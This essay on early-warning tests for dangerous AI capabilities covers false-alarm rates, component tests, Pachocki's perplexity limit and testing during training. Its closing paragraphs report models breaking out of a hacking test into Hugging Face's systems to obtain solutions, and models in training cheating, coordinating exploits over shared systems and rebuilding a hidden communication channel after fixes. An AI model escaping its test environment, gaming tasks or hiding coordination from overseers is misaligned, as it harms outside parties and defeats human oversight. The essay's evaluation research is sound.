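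That rule gives earlier warnings, but also more false alarms. Suppose a company runs 200 tests, and in 10 of them the model really is close to a dangerous level. If the tests catch 90% of those cases and wrongly flag 10% of the rest, they produce 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm leads to a closer look, but a company is unlikely to halt training at every alarm when two in three are false.

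The rule also becomes less informative as models improve. Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of its research threshold, and had to rely on more subjective judgements than it wanted. Once testers can't rule out an ability in any new model, every new model triggers the same warning, and the rule no longer shows which one is close to having the ability.

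OpenAI may soon change its capability levels. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for hacking. If a model reached the Critical level, the 2025 version would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

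The early-warning tests in Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, were meant to flag a model if it might reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of testing. The company aimed to run a round for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. This is a sensible way to define an alert level, but choosing the score that triggers an alert still requires a forecast of how much a model could improve between rounds.

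All three companies rely partly on tests of simpler tasks that stand in for the full harm. None of the rules described here gives a general way to convert a score on those tests into months of warning.

### A limit based on loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a warning signal that doesn't depend on choosing the right tasks. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss.

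Pachocki expects major new abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and writes that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He suggests that companies agree on a limit and not cross it until they can monitor AI systems better.

An ordinary test checks for a particular ability without showing when it will arrive, whereas Pachocki's proposal predicts when a major new ability will arrive without specifying which one. It resembles the loss threshold that Du and colleagues found for exam questions, but they identified theirs from models that had already crossed it. Pachocki named his in advance, which makes it a real prediction, though it will be hard to score unless people agree beforehand on what counts as a major new ability.

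A common limit on loss per token would treat companies unequally because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides it into 1,400 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.71 and 0.63, so with a limit between those values, only the second appears to have passed it. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would fix this.

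The other objections are harder to answer. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a company could deliberately worsen a model's perplexity with little effect on the abilities the company cares about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity would be harder to manipulate than most measures, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough because post-training could still make a model dangerous.

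OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published eight days after Pachocki's proposal, calls for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. OpenAI would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), writing under the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The thresholds do give little protection if a developer can pass them on its own word, but his criticism is too harsh if someone outside the companies judges the safeguards.

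### Which remedies suit which tasks

Component tests, which measure the parts of a harmful task separately, work best when people already know all the parts. Their main weakness is that an unmeasured part can make the estimated success rate far too high. If a model succeeds at each of ten known steps 90% of the time, it should complete the task about 35% of the time. If the task has an eleventh step that the model manages only 1% of the time, the true figure is about 0.35%.

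Biology provides a possible example. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a study in which non-experts tried to write a workable protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of success were 4.7 times as high for those with an advanced AI model as for those with only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of mid-2025 models on completing multi-stage work, though it could have missed a small effect. The written test measured a real improvement, but anyone who treated it as a measure of the whole task would have warned of danger too early.

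Component tests can also miss a danger because a model may find a route that avoids the steps being measured. When a task depends on one key idea, these tests measure the other parts of the task but not whether the model can find that idea.

Making many attempts at the full task produces fewer false alarms, since a real success proves that the model can do it under the test conditions. But a model can appear to succeed by obtaining the solutions elsewhere. CSIS reports that OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test in July 2026 and entered the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained solutions to the test. A score based on those solutions would not have measured the skill the test was designed for, though the break-in itself showed considerable skill.

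Repeated attempts at a conjunctive task give warning even when nobody knows the steps. On a lock-like task, they give warning only if the model finds the idea it needs occasionally before it finds it reliably.

Giving a model hints or human help lets testers anticipate a capability with fewer attempts. In the horizon formula, doing half the work for the model has the same effect as doubling its horizon. A model that would succeed alone once in 10,000 attempts would then succeed once in 100, so testers would need about 300 attempts to see a success instead of 30,000. This works if the difficulty is spread evenly over the task. If nearly all of it lies in one step and the hint covers that step, the model may succeed every time with the hint and never without it.

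With a lock-like task, testers can give the model the missing idea and see whether it can do the rest. Success would show that the idea is the only obstacle, but not when, or whether, the model will find it on its own. Testers also need a control group. If they reveal two digits of a four-digit combination, a random guesser will open the lock once in 100 tries, so a model that succeeds at that rate has shown no skill.

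A model that can do a dangerous task with human help is sometimes already a threat, because attackers can work with it too. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without AI. A model that doesn't help a novice may still provide the only thing a well-equipped laboratory is missing.

On an all-or-nothing task, frequent tests during training can show soon afterward that a model has found the solution, but they can't show it beforehand. In Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment, a model went from a success rate under 1% to solving every puzzle within one run of reinforcement learning, so tests before and after the run would have shown only the jump. Measurements inside the network might give advance warning, but so far only for simple, well-understood abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should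 have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models.

Testing during training also doesn't help if nobody acts on the results. According to one timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had a warning weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. Models in training had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they used shared computer systems to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI found out when this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training. Within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the break-in.
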